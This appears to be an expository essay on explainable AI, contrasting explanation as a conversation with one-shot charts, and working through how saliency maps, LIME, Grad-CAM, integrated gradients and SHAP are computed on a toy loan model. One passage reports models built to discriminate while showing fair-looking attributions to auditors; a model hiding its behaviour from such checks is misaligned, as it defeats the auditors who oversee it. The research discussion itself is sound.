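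In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, Schober and Clark (1989) designed an experiment to rule out the possibility that participants in a conversation simply get more information than outsiders. A director and a matcher, who were strangers, arranged 12 tangram figures over several rounds. Overhearers, also strangers with the same background knowledge, tried to arrange the figures by listening to the conversation. Some listened from the beginning, and others joined at the third round.

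The matchers placed about 99% of the figures correctly. Overhearers who listened from the beginning placed about 88% correctly, and those who joined late about 68%. The early overhearers heard every word the matchers heard. Lack of time does not seem to explain the gap, because overhearers who could pause the tape as often as they liked did not appear to do better.

Schober and Clark attributed the difference to taking part in the conversation. A matcher who was lost could say so, and the director would try again. The pair settled on the first way of seeing a figure that suited them both, and they moved on once the matcher had found it, whether or not an overhearer had. Speakers in a later experiment seemed to recognise this difference. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) gave directors a new partner partway through the task, the directors returned to longer and more tentative descriptions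 for someone who had only listened in, much as they did for a newcomer.

A person looking at a one-shot explanation is in the same position as an overhearer. The explanation may be complete and accurate, but the viewer cannot interrupt, and the designer does not know which part the viewer has misunderstood. The overhearer experiment is strong evidence against judging an explanation by its content alone, because the two groups received the same content but differed in how well they understood it.

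Two facts limit what this finding implies for a chart. Overhearers who listened from the start still got most of the figures right, so being unable to respond made the task harder but not impossible. They were also listening to descriptions tailored to somebody else, whereas a designer can write for the people who will read the chart. Writing for a silent audience may not help much, however. In a 1999 experiment, Jean Fox Tree found that listeners identified tangrams more accurately after overhearing a dialogue than after hearing a monologue, possibly because the other person's questions helped them too. A bank might therefore help applicants by printing the questions that earlier applicants asked.

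Finding the right tangram is also easier than understanding an explanation. The matcher only had to work out which figure the director meant. An applicant can know exactly what the debt bar refers to and still not understand why debt counted so heavily.

### Tutors who held back their explanations

Tutoring comes closer to explaining, since the learner has to understand how something works. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001) had 11 nursing students and biology majors, none trained as tutors, teach eighth-graders how blood circulates. Each tutor worked with one pupil for about 1.8 hours on an 86-sentence passage from a biology textbook. About a week later, the pupils defined terms, drew the path of the blood and answered 70 questions.

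In the first study, the tutors could teach however they liked, and they mostly lectured. The average tutor made 621 statements in a session, including 327 explanations, while the average pupil asked 14 questions. For about a third of the sentences in the passage, the tutor began explaining as soon as the page turned. The pupils' scores for defining terms rose from 13% to 46%, and 8 of the 11 ended with a correct picture of the circulation, which none had at the start.

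However, the amount of explaining correlated only with shallow knowledge, such as facts stated in the text. Scores on harder questions correlated with how often pupils said, unprompted, what they did or did not understand. Their answers when a tutor asked "do you understand?" did not correlate with learning.

A week after their first session, the same tutors taught 11 different pupils. Chi and colleagues asked them to hold back explanations and feedback and instead prompt the pupils with questions like "What's going on here?" Explanations fell from 327 to 7 per session. Pupils' own statements rose from 206 to 375, and the sessions took as long as before.

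| Type of question in the final test | Tutors taught freely | Tutors held back explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated in the passage | 64% | 65% |
| Answer requires combining sentences | 45% | 46% |
| Answer requires a correct mental model | 35% | 33% |
| Everyday health question | 31% | 41% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after Chi and colleagues adjusted for earlier knowledge and reading ability. Removing nearly all the explanations did not detectably reduce learning, but the more interactive sessions did not detectably increase it either. With only 11 pupils in each, the studies could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The prompted pupils also started ahead, and rose from 22% to 45% on the definitions, a smaller gain than the first group's. The tutors had more practice by the time they taught these pupils, and no group studied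 the passage without a tutor.

Both groups had a written explanation in front of them, the textbook passage, so the results don't show that pupils can do without explanations. The prompted pupils read aloud from the passage far more often than the pupils whose tutors explained things. How much the prompted pupils learned also depended heavily on how well they could read, which was not true of the other group. Telling pupils the answer also worked well for particular facts. Nine of the tutors in the first study had given away the answers to some test questions. On those questions, their pupils earned 75% of the available points, while the pupils whom the same tutors later prompted earned 44%.

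The tutoring studies support the psychological reading from Section 1, that understanding depends on the explainee's own activity, more strongly than they support the need for an exchange. In the prompted sessions, neither the number of turns nor the number of extended exchanges predicted how much a pupil learned. Chi and colleagues also describe a 1994 experiment in which pupils read a nearly identical passage. An experimenter prompted one group to explain each sentence to themselves, while the other group read the passage twice. The prompted group learned more, even though most of the prompts were as general as "What else does it mean to you?" and could have been printed on the page.

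When an explanation is given may matter more than how much is said. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring by experts in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (2003). Students seldom learned unless they had reached an impasse, whatever explanation the tutor gave. Once they were stuck, explanations sometimes helped. An impasse is one kind of trigger, meaning a puzzle or surprise that makes someone want an explanation. If a chart appears beside every decision, most of the people who see it will not be puzzled by the decision.

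Unlike the studies above, VanLehn et al. (2007) compared dialogue with the same content in writing, in seven experiments on physics. When the text suited the students' level, dialogue with a human or computer tutor was not reliably better than reading. When beginners studied material written for more advanced students, they learned more from dialogue. This suggests that a one-shot explanation can be adequate for readers it suits, and that conversation is most valuable when the explainer has misjudged the audience. Data scientists who design charts for loan applicants run an obvious risk of misjudging them.

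### The realist objection

Wesley Salmon thought the quality of an explanation did not depend on its audience. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), he held that to explain an event is to show how it fits into the network of causes that produced it. On this view, burnt toast explains why a smoke alarm went off even if nobody is home. A correct explanation is no worse because someone cannot follow it, though that person may need help. Kirfel and colleagues count Salmon, David Lewis and Michael Strevens among the theorists who have studied explanation largely apart from conversation.

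In 1987 Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected to van Fraassen's account. If context alone determines what is relevant, someone who believes in astrology can ask why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and mean "what in the stars brought it about?" A true statement about the positions of the planets that day would then qualify as an answer. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that a theory of explanation must restrict which relations can count as relevant. Banks face this problem in practice. An applicant who is convinced that the model penalises her street may be satisfied by an answer about her street, whether or not the model used her address.

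The usual reply is that the truth of what an explainer says and the success of the act of explaining are separate requirements. Lewis, a realist about causes, supplied much of this reply in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He argued that to explain an event is to give someone information about its causal history. The information can be true and the act can still fail if the listener already knew it or needed a different part of the history. Peter Railton had proposed a similar division in 1981, between an ideal text that sets out everything that produced an event and the portion of it that speakers convey to meet their listeners' needs. Salmon later accepted a version of this view.

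The reply handles well the case of a debt bar that is correct but that the applicant can't use, since the bank has told the truth but still has more to explain. Accepting the reply means giving up the strictest form of the exchange view, according to which nothing about an explanation is good or bad until somebody has understood it.

It does not rescue the product view, though. For a neural network, something close to Railton's ideal text already exists, since anyone with the model's numbers can print every multiplication that led to the refusal. The printout would be a complete and accurate causal history, but it would not explain the refusal to anyone. Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that an explanation should include only the causes that made a difference, and that there is an objective fact about which ones did. This excludes most of the printout. But whether a factor made a difference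 depends on the alternative it is compared with, which is why the shut kitchen door mattered for one question about the alarm and not for another. A developer therefore has to decide which question an explanation answers before checking that it contains the right causes, and that decision depends on who is asking.

The two requirements also call for different tests. Chi and colleagues could check their pupils' answers against settled biology. People discussing a neural network's output usually have no comparable reference, and grounding does not replace one. Clark's criterion for grounding is that both parties believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant. A loan officer who misreads the debt bar and explains that reading clearly can meet this criterion, even though the applicant then shares the mistake.

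## How saliency maps and feature attributions are computed, and which question they answer

Between 2013 and 2017, computer scientists published five methods that researchers still use to draw heat maps and bar charts of a model's inputs. Each measures how the model's output responds when the input changes, but they change the input in different ways, so two methods can give different numbers for the same decision without either being wrong.

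A model with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a bank computes an applicant's risk score f from two facts:

f = 10a + 20b + 30ab

Here a is 1 if she recently made a late payment, b is 1 if her debt is high, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term adds 30 points only when a and b are both 1. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 30. This applicant has both problems, so she scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60.

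### Gradient saliency: the effect of a small change

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a neural network's score for a class such as "dog". The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but a straight-line formula approximates it well for images very close to the original:

f(x) ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

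The x's are the pixel values, c is a constant, and each weight wᵢ is the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and the map shows the largest of its three derivatives, ignoring signs.

A bright pixel is therefore one where a small change would move the score a lot. The map doesn't show whether the change would raise or lower the score.

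In the loan model, the derivative for the late payment is 10 + 30b = 40, and the derivative for high debt is 20 + 30a = 50. Each happens to equal the amount by which removing that problem would lower her score. Together they add up to 90, more than her whole score, because each includes the 30 points that the two problems produce together. Gradients measure how sensitive the score is to each problem and do not divide the score between them.

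### LIME: a simple formula for similar cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, defined explaining a prediction as "presenting textual or visual artifacts" that help people understand how parts of the input relate to it. This is close to the product view, although they also wrote that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience. Their method, LIME, works in four steps:

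1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random. For an image, LIME greys out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a simple formula g that predicts those outputs from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The formula g is the one that minimises

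Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy z, the list z′ records which parts are present (1) or absent (0), f(z) is the model's output, and g(z′) is the simple formula's prediction. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how quickly it shrinks. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of parts in the formula.

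The loan model has only four possible applicants. Suppose LIME gives weight 1 to the real applicant, ½ to each applicant with one problem fewer, and ¼ to the applicant with neither. The best-fitting formula is about −13.3 + 30a + 40b, so the chart shows bars of 30 and 40. If all four applicants have equal weight, the bars are 25 and 35. As the weight on the applicant with neither problem approaches zero, the bars approach 40 and 50. A viewer who does not know the weights cannot tell which of these comparisons the chart shows.

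LIME can still be useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The highlighted words included "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer could not have found this fault in the data from the accuracy figure, but would know what to fix after seeing the highlighted words.

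### Grad-CAM: regions that support a class

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, some popular gradient-based maps looked almost the same whichever animal they were supposed to explain. Their method uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains many pattern detectors. Each detector k produces a grid Aₖ that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position in the image.

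Grad-CAM first calculates how much each detector matters for the chosen class:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here f is the score for the class, (i, j) is a position in the grid, the sum runs over all positions, and Z is the number of positions. The weight αₖ is thus the detector's average derivative. The method then adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ(i, j))

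The sum runs over the detectors, and L(i, j) is the heat at position (i, j). In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid was only 14 by 14, so the smooth heat map a viewer sees is stretched from 196 numbers.

The maps for "cat" and "dog" now highlight different animals. But Grad-CAM computes each map from one class's score, so neither map shows why the network preferred one class to the other. The same patch of fur might support both classes. Grad-CAM remains a standard point of comparison. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) included it as the "canonical baseline" among seven methods for producing heat maps of paintings.

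### Integrated gradients: the route from a baseline

Suppose a different bank's risk score rises with debt up to £50,000 and then stays flat. For an applicant who owes £80,000, the gradient for debt is zero, even if debt accounts for most of her score. This gradient correctly describes the effect of a small repayment, but it's a poor explanation of why her score is high.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered such zeros a basic weakness of gradients. Their method, integrated gradients, uses an explicit baseline, as some earlier methods did. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the gradient on the way:

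IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + t(x − r))/∂xᵢ dt

Here x is the actual input, r is the baseline, and t is the fraction of the distance covered from r to x. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that path. In practice, averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points approximates it. The attributions for all features add up to f(x) − f(r), the difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness.

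For the loan applicant, the baseline is someone with neither problem. At a fraction t of the way along the route, a and b both equal t, so the derivatives are 10 + 30t and 20 + 30t. Their averages over the route are 25 and 35, which add up to 60.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero, such as a black image for a photograph. They note that an image of random noise would also qualify, but black may produce cleaner pictures. They say a near-zero score lets people read the attributions as shares of the output and ignore the baseline.

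The choice of baseline affects every attribution. A completely black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so its attribution is zero even if the network recognised a panther by its black fur. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. An eye specialist choosing between two grades would probably prefer a comparison with a milder case.

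### Shapley values and SHAP: every order of adding features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In their method, SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

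The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, n is the total number of features, and an exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The value function v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S, so the last bracket is the amount that feature i adds to that set. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i, so φᵢ is the average amount that i adds over all orders.

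In the loan model, the late payment and the high debt can be introduced in two orders, starting from an applicant with neither. The late payment adds 10 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 25. The high debt adds 20 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, an average of 35.

Shapley values match the results of integrated gradients in some cases, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, £1,000 based on income and £3,000 based on property. With a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients attributes the whole £1,000 offer to income, because the income limit stays smaller as both limits rise proportionally from zero to their actual values. Shapley values attribute £500 to each limit, because neither produces an offer without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between such results somewhat subjective.

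Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of numbers, the Shapley values, has three properties. The numbers and a base value add up to the model's output, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The set is unique only once the developer has chosen the value function v, because, as *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each value function produces a different set of Shapley values.

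Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the developer has to choose what to put in its place. Software usually fills the gap with values from a background dataset, such as a sample of past applicants. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that changing the background dataset changes the quantity the software is estimating. The software usually has to estimate because there are so many sets S, more than a million for a model with 20 features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) treats exact calculation as impractical unless the model has few features or a special structure, though it still calls the Shapley value the de facto standard.

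### One applicant and three contrasts

The baseline in these methods plays the part of van Fraassen's contrast class, the alternatives implied by a why-question. Shapley values for the same applicant change completely when the developer compares her with someone else:

| She is compared with an applicant who has | That applicant's score | Late payment | High debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither problem | 0 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
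| only the late payment | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| only the high debt | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

All these numbers are exact. When both applicants have a late payment, it gets zero because it cannot account for a difference between them.

Suppose the refused applicant has a sister with the same high debt but no late payment, and the bank approved the sister. If the applicant asks why the bank treated them differently, the late payment is the entire answer. A chart that compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem ranks her debt first. Nothing on the chart is false, but she could easily conclude that the bank cared more about her debt than about the late payment that set her apart from her sister.

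In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) recommend treating Shapley attributions as contrasts of this kind. They show that attributions against a background dataset are the average of those against each of its members. If a quarter of the applicants in the background have only the late payment, a quarter have only the high debt and half have neither, the chart shows 22.5 for the late payment and 30 for the debt, values that no single comparison produces.

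Comparing this applicant with an average is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the applicant differs from applicants in general. But the developer usually chooses the comparison, by supplying the background dataset or accepting the software's default. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list five mathematical choices that can determine an attribution, including one they phrase as "Compared to what?" They write that users rarely see these choices, and they propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. A bank could do something similar by stating above the chart what the applicant is being compared with.

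Hidden choices also help explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually makes sense only once somebody has specified the comparison.

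### Two complaints that critics often merge

Two common complaints about these methods are that an attribution misdescribes the model, and that even an accurate attribution doesn't answer the question people have. Researchers can check the first by comparing the attribution with the model, without involving viewers. To check the second, they have to know who is looking and what puzzles them. The claim that explaining is a joint activity therefore supports only the second complaint.

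In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) first set out mathematical problems with Shapley values, then argue separately that the values do not fit what people expect of an explanation.

### Attributions that misdescribe the model

The best-known tests of whether a saliency map misdescribes a network come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues. A network's weights contain everything it has learned from its training data. The researchers replaced these weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and drew the saliency map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot help a developer find out what the network learned.

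*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) also describes a related test, which compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels that have no real connection to the images. A map that looks the same for both networks cannot reflect what connects the images to their correct labels.

These tests were needed because a map can look convincing without depending on the model. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a photograph without using the network, and a viewer may take the outlines as evidence that the network relied on the right object. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency, was among the methods that failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had sharpened Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by guided backpropagation maps, so the fine detail in the combined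 maps came from a method that fails the tests.

Passing the random-weights test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier, found that its maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model really sees. The result only establishes that the maps depend on the weights.

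Shapley values can misdescribe a model for a different reason. Suppose a bank's data include income, debt and the ratio between them. If the software calculating Shapley values replaces an applicant's income with someone else's but keeps the old ratio, it creates an applicant who could not exist. The model never learned to score such applicants, yet their scores affect the attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 by building models that discriminated illegally in realistic cases but behaved differently in impossible ones, so that the attributions looked fair.

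Developers can avoid impossible applicants by filling gaps only with values that fit the known features, but SHAP can then give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Merrick and Taly invented a hiring model for a removals firm. The model recommends every man and no women, regardless of how well they lift. In their imaginary pool of applicants, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, this version of SHAP gives 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, as though the model used both equally. A version that breaks the link between the features gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting.

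Whether 0.05 for lifting is an error depends on which question the attribution should answer. In this pool, learning that someone lifts well makes it certain that he is a man, and therefore that the model will recommend him. An auditor looking for proxies, such as postcodes that stand in for race, may want an attribution that reflects this kind of link, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses. Some disputes about whether an attribution is accurate are therefore disputes about which question it should answer.

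### What the impossibility theorems prove

Suppose the bank replaced its model with f = 25a + 35b. The applicant would still score 60, and her chart, which compares her with someone who has neither problem, would still show 25 and 35. Removing the late payment from her record would lower her score to 20 under the original model, and she would get the loan, but under the replacement it would lower her score only to 35, and the bank would refuse her again. She cannot tell from the chart whether removing the late payment would get her the loan.

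In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a stronger, general version of this. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

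The theorem also rests on assumptions about the data and the model:

- The feature varies continuously, like debt in pounds, so the yes-or-no loan model falls outside the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for features with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline includes cases outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of models is flexible enough to behave in any way the user is considering near the applicant and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

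The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, for example that risk rises with debt or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

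The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave in opposite ways near the applicant. For example, suppose debt is the only feature, the applicant owes £50,000, and the baseline is no debt. Both models give her a risk score of 60 and the baseline a score of 0. Because of completeness, the attribution for debt is 60 in both. In one model, the score rises steadily with debt, so repaying £5,000 lowers hers to 54. In the other, the score climbs to 70 at £40,000 of debt and then falls steadily to 60 at £50,000, so the same repayment raises hers to 65.

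The number 60 is accurate for both models, but it accounts for the difference between owing £50,000 and owing nothing, and the applicant wanted to know about owing £45,000. So the theorem mainly supports the complaint that attributions answer questions nobody asked, although Bilodeau and colleagues proved it without using any theory of conversation.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary models. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval, and tested whether attributions revealed which direction to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because the tasks concerned small changes,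 but no method did well on images.

They propose deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the model many times on altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels in a watermark with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. Someone has to specify the question, but can do so without a conversation.

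In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the developer retrains the model, and complete, meaning it ranks every feature. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. Two equally good models can rely on two related features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of the models.

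Their example is a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio. If a bank trains it 20 times from different random starting points, SHAP may rank income first in about half the runs and the ratio first in the other half. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their solution is to average the attributions of at least 25 models and report a tie where the features are interchangeable. This makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then describes the collection of models rather than the one that refused the applicant.

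The 2022 theorem limits what a user can infer from a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues misread it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Another response is to change the value function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* discusses flaws in the usual definition of SHAP scores and gives a new definition based on logic, which starts from sets of features that guarantee the prediction. In the loan model, the late payment and the high debt lead to a refusal only together. If v(S) is 1 when the features in S guarantee a refusal and 0 otherwise, each receives ½. An applicant is more likely to care about the refusal, which these numbers explain, than about the score, which 25 and 35 explain.

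### Choosing the contrast for a viewer

A one-shot chart can partly address the complaint about unasked questions. The bank could label its chart "compared with an applicant who has no late payments and low debt", so that a viewer with a different comparison in mind would notice the mismatch. It could also print several charts. The two-fact loan model allows only three other possible applicants for comparison, but a model with ten yes-or-no facts allows 1,023, so the bank would have to guess which ones matter or ask the applicant. It could ask with a five-option menu instead of a full dialogue.

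Letting the applicant choose the comparison would not make the numbers accurate. If the software fills gaps with combinations of values that no real applicant could have, it can misdescribe the model whichever comparison she chooses. She might also trust the result more because she chose the comparison, and have no way of noticing that it is wrong.

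## The 2019 literature review and its claim about explaining

While some computer scientists were developing attribution methods, DARPA's explainable-AI programme was funding others to build systems that explain themselves. It also funded a small team to review what psychologists, philosophers and earlier AI researchers knew about explaining. Mueller, Hoffman, Clancey, Klein and Abigail Emrey delivered the review in February 2018 and an expanded version a year later.

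Hoffman, Mueller and Klein, who all worked on the 2019 review, had already surveyed experiments on causal reasoning in *Explaining explanation, part 2* (2017). The 2019 version added nearly 200 references and a chapter on experiments in which people used explainable systems. In *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, Hoffman (2019) put the literature review at 591 items and then 152 more. Even so, Mueller and colleagues call it "necessarily selective" and say they wanted to make a compendium of key ideas. A compendium can show that many writers share a view, but not how much evidence there is against it.

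They also warn readers about the evidence from psychology. In their opinion the field has no comprehensive theory of explanation that makes strong predictions, so they present its results as a list of hypotheses. Most of the experiments tested either college students on simplified problems or schoolchildren to study how thinking develops. Mueller and colleagues advise caution in generalising, as researchers often do, from these groups to "people" and from simple tasks to complex computer systems. Their main claims are about adults who use such systems at work, so the warning applies to them too.

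### The model the programme began with

The programme's early model of explaining had four steps, from the system generating an explanation to the user performing better. Hoffman and colleagues say it was meant to show developers what to measure: whether the explanation had the features of a good one, whether it satisfied the user, what mental model the user had formed, how well the user performed, and whether the user relied on the system when appropriate.

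The model is useful as a checklist. If a bank's loan officers like a chart but cannot predict the software's decisions, the developers know the problem lies between receiving the chart and understanding it. But the model doesn't describe what happens between those steps, and this omission led to the later complaint about "spoon feeding". Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s in which people remembered material better after thinking about its meaning than after attending to its surface features. Those experiments tested memory for words, so they support the general point that mental effort matters but cannot show how much effort a loan chart should require.

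The four steps also begin with the system, whether or not anyone wants an explanation, and end once performance has improved. Mueller and colleagues disagreed with both assumptions.

### When material becomes an explanation

Mueller and colleagues hold that a candidate explanation, such as a paragraph or a heat map, becomes an explanation if it has a good effect on a particular person, which depends on four things together:

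- the material itself
- what the person already knows and believes
- the situation and its immediate demands
- what the person is trying to do in that situation

How useful a bank's chart is depends on who reads it, when, and for what purpose. An applicant who doesn't count her car loan as debt will misread the debt bar. A loan officer who understands the chart on a quiet morning may get nothing from it when a customer is waiting. The same officer may find it helpful for writing a refusal letter but useless for deciding whether to override the refusal.

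Material can also explain something that nobody intended it to explain. Suppose a developer is puzzled by a run of strange refusals and finds an old memo about the bank's switch to recording debt in thousands of pounds. The memo only describes a change of format, but it may explain the refusals to her better than any chart.

Part of this argument is a definition, which no experiment can test. But the claim that the same material helps one person and not another is empirical, and experiments support it. Mueller and colleagues cite Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2016), who showed that learners' goals affect which explanations count as good. In the physics experiments by VanLehn's group, students learned well from text that suited their level, which supports the claim about prior knowledge.

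### A false story that satisfies

A familiar objection to defining explanations by their effects is that a false account can qualify. If a loan officer tells an applicant she was refused because of her street, and she stops worrying about the refusal, then the officer has explained it under this definition, even if the model never used her address.

Mueller and colleagues collected a good deal of evidence that people judge explanations to be good even when the reasoning has gaps, and that they often notice how little they understand something only when asked to explain it themselves. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who knew why a decision aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. An accurate account of a system's weaknesses can therefore increase over-reliance.

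Their answer to the objection is to measure satisfaction separately from understanding. A person who understands a system should predict what it will do, including when it will go wrong. The applicant who believes the story about her street would predict that the model will mark her neighbours down for the same reason. A researcher could check this by changing the address on an application and running the model again.

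Prediction is a much better test of an explanation than satisfaction, but some false explanations pass it. Suppose a model marks applicants down for low income, but the explanation says it marks them down for living on a particular street. If most people on that street are poor, the explanation will predict most of their results correctly. It will fail when a well-paid neighbour applies. Researchers who use prediction tests therefore have to include unusual cases, where a true explanation and a plausible but false one lead to different predictions.

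Mueller and colleagues also accept that a simple and perhaps misleading explanation can be useful if it helps someone avoid a mistake. One example is the old story about bacteria eating glucose, which helped medical students remember a diagnostic rule. Such a story has a good effect and supports correct predictions, so their definition seems to include it unless they also require faithfulness.

In the evaluations that Mueller and colleagues reviewed in 2019, few researchers examined users' mental models directly, and none gave a comparison group obviously bad explanations. Without such a group, an experimenter cannot tell whether people benefited from an explanation's content or merely from receiving an explanation.

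### What makes someone want an explanation

The review contains a table of ten triggers, which pairs each question a person might have with something the person is trying to achieve. Seven of them could arise at a bank:

| Question | What the person wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How do I use it? | To get the main task done | A new loan officer opens the software for the first time |
| What did it just do? | To feel they know enough | An officer sees a refusal and wonders what led to it |
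| What will it do next? | To know how far to rely on it | An officer has forty similar applications to process |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | To stay in control | An officer thinks that a refusal is a mistake |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | To adapt or find a way around them | An officer has noticed bad decisions about self-employed people |
| What would it have done if x was different? | To satisfy curiosity, or to judge how far to trust it | An applicant wonders whether repaying her car loan would have helped |
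| Why didn't it do z? | To satisfy curiosity, or to judge how far to trust it | An applicant had expected the bank to approve her |

A chart of feature attributions mainly addresses the question "What did it just do?" A complete explanation would have to answer every question in the table, but Mueller and colleagues point out that a person may have only one or two of them in mind. They suggest giving the minimum necessary information. To do that, a designer first has to find out which question the person has.

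The table synthesizes earlier writing and does not measure how often people ask each question. It also combines puzzles with questions that any new user would ask, such as "How do I use it?", which can come up when nothing surprising has happened.

A 2020 thesis by Lamia Alam offers better evidence about surprise. Alam tested explanations in a simulated AI system for medical diagnosis and found that they affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Mueller and colleagues, including Alam, cited the thesis in 2021 when they turned their conclusions into fourteen design principles, one of which is that the need for an explanation is "triggered". Alam's result supports the idea that timing matters, though the false-story objection casts doubt on trust and satisfaction as measures.

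Because these moments may be hard for an algorithm to predict, Mueller and colleagues suggest letting users ask for explanations when they need them. But people who rely on a system too much are often not surprised when they should be. A loan officer who wrongly believes that self-employed people rarely repay their loans will take a bad refusal as confirmation and won't ask for an explanation. A bank that wants to reduce over-reliance may therefore have to interrupt officers who haven't asked for one.

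In other principles on the list, Mueller and colleagues advise designers to study the work people will do with a system and to combine several kinds of material. For example, they expect a set of related heat maps to explain more than a single heat map or a set of examples would alone. They add that following this advice does not guarantee success, and that designers still have to test each system with its intended users.

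### Exploring the system

An answer often leads to another question, so Mueller and colleagues prefer the term "explaining" to "explanations". They think users should be able to investigate a system for themselves, especially when it makes errors or is close to the limits of its ability. With what they call adjustable replay, a loan officer could rerun an earlier case with the debt removed. Users could also return a copy of the model to its untrained state, train it on different data and see which decisions change.

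The evidence Mueller and colleagues cite for exploration includes experiments in which people who could correct a program's mistakes, and undo their corrections, formed better mental models and performed better. They leave open whether exploring particular cases is enough to teach someone how a system works in general.

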